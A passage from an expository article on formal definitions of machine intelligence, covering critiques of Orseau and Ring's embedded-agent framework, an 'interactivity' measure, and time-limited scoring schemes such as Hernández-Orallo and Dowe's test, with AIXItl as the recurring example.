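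This rules out a theorem that one agent eventually does as well as all others in every environment of this kind. It doesn't rule out an agent that is best on average, or one that does as well as the others in a restricted class of environments. The environment that singles out π has to contain a description of π, so a universal mixture gives that environment little weight if the description is long, but AIXItl's description is quite short.

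An environment that doesn't wait for the agent can deny reward to many agents, even without any information about their programs. For example, it could give a reward of 1 for any action at the first tick and nothing afterwards, so every agent that needs two or more ticks to act would receive 0.

### Who chooses the agent?

Critics object that Orseau and Ring's final definition leaves the design of the agent open. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) calls the framework elegant and general, but points out that it provides no way to calculate ρ. The framework assumes nothing about what the agent observes, so the agent has no data from which to estimate ρ. Hibbard concludes that the framework is not a basis for solving the problem of agents that are part of their world. Orseau and Ring themselves write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", meaning the universe we live in.

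MIRI also objects that the definition measures intelligence from the standpoint of a super-intelligent designer who thinks about the world from outside and selects an agent to put into it. An agent inside the world cannot do this. Orseau and Ring acknowledge part of the problem when they write that only the programmers who define the initial program make a genuine choice, and that these programmers are also part of the environment.

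Both objections are correct, but they matter more for building an agent than for comparing agents. If we know the world, as in the bit-copying game, we can use the definition to calculate which of two programs does better. In an unknown world, the definition describes what a good design would achieve but gives little help in finding one. Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow tasks it may even be a step back from Russell's approach, because it hides the exchange of actions and percepts and makes actions harder to reason about.

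In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (December 2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues also place the agent inside an environment that computes it. They say Orseau and Ring did not consider how an agent learns with limited capacity. Their environment can carry out any computation, and each part of it changes according to its immediate surroundings, as in the Game of Life. The agent is a finite automaton within it, and one step of the agent may take several steps of the environment.

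The size of the agent's internal state provably limits its capacity, so there are always some patterns of behaviour it cannot produce, even if nobody imposes a budget. However, this guarantee only covers what agents cannot do, and it doesn't identify an agent that matches its rivals.

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for such agents, which they call interactivity:

$$
\text{interactivity} \;=\; K(\text{future behaviour}) \;-\; K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour}),
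$$

where $K$ is again the length of the shortest program, and the second term allows this program to use the agent's past behaviour. An agent that always does the same thing scores low because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores low, since its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires complex behaviour that follows from past experience.

The maximum possible interactivity depends on the agent's capacity. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could on a version of interactivity that measures complexity by the agent's own prediction errors. They tested this version on agents that observed only their own actions. Deep neural networks with the common ReLU activation could not sustain their interactivity, while deep linear networks could, and adding layers increased it considerably.

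An agent with high interactivity may still be too late to avoid a car, because interactivity doesn't measure whether its actions arrive in time to earn a reward. The approach shows how a world can limit an agent without an explicit budget, but it doesn't replace AIXItl's guarantee with one about acting in time.

### Putting time into the score

We can also leave the agent's design open and change how we score it. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) describes two ways to do this. The agent can have unlimited time but a score weighted by the resources it uses, or a fixed amount of time and a score based on the reward it earns in that time. Ben Goertzel proposed a simple measure of the first kind in 2010.

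Schaul and colleagues consider weighting by resources seriously flawed because "hyperactive" agents can exploit it. Suppose the score is reward divided by time. An agent that acts at random, earning 0.01 per action on average and making a million actions per second, scores 10,000. A careful agent that takes one action per second and earns 1 for it scores 1. The random agent benefits because the environment is ready for a new action whenever the agent is. An environment with its own ticks would prevent this, since no agent could act more than once per tick.

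Schaul and colleagues therefore prefer a fixed total budget, divided into a learning phase and an evaluation phase. The agent decides when to switch and cannot go back. Its score is the average reward per completed episode in the evaluation phase alone. An agent that never switches scores 0, as AIXItl would if its preparation used up the budget. Schaul and colleagues would also rather let the environment run on while the agent thinks, treating each missed turn as a "pass". Slowness then hurts the agent more in games where a pass matters more.

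In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) developed a test meant to work for agents of any speed. They argue that ignoring time would make intelligent systems seem easier to build than they are, because exhaustive search would then be good enough. They considered giving the agent a fixed time slot for each action, but someone would have to choose its length. A few seconds would favour humans, whereas an observation every nanosecond suits some agents and one every thousand years might suit others.

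Their environments wait for each action, but the session ends after a fixed time τ, much as a player's clock runs down in speed chess. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and random behaviour earns 0 on average. The score is an average per action, which removes the advantage of merely acting often. An agent could still act quickly at random until its average was positive and then stop. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count only the first $n^{*}$ rewards:

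$$
n^{*} \;=\; \Bigl\lfloor\, n \cdot \frac{\text{time of the last action}}{\tau} \Bigr\rfloor ,
$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose an agent acts once per second and receives −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1. Its average is now 0.2, so it stops. If the session lasts ten seconds, $n^{*}$ is 5 · 5/10, rounded down to 2. Only the first two rewards count, and the agent scores −1.

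The full test has many sessions, each in a new environment. The first lasts one microsecond, and each later one is 50% longer than the one before. The environments become more complex after good results and simpler after bad ones. The final score is the average over all sessions, and the examiners can stop the test at any time. A human scores 0 if the test ends after microseconds but should score above 0 after several minutes. A very fast and intelligent agent should score above 0 in both cases.

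By this rule, the AIXItl that needs 35 years per move would score 0 in the first 86 sessions, which last 88 years in total. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that speed matters less the longer the test runs. The early zeros affect the average less and less, and sessions eventually become long enough for any given agent to make many moves. In the limit of endless testing, AIXItl's slowness would no longer affect its score.

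Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that ignores speed. The only change is that each session ends after a set number of interactions instead of a set time. AIXItl would then get as many moves per session as a quick agent, but the examiners would have to wait 35 years for each move.
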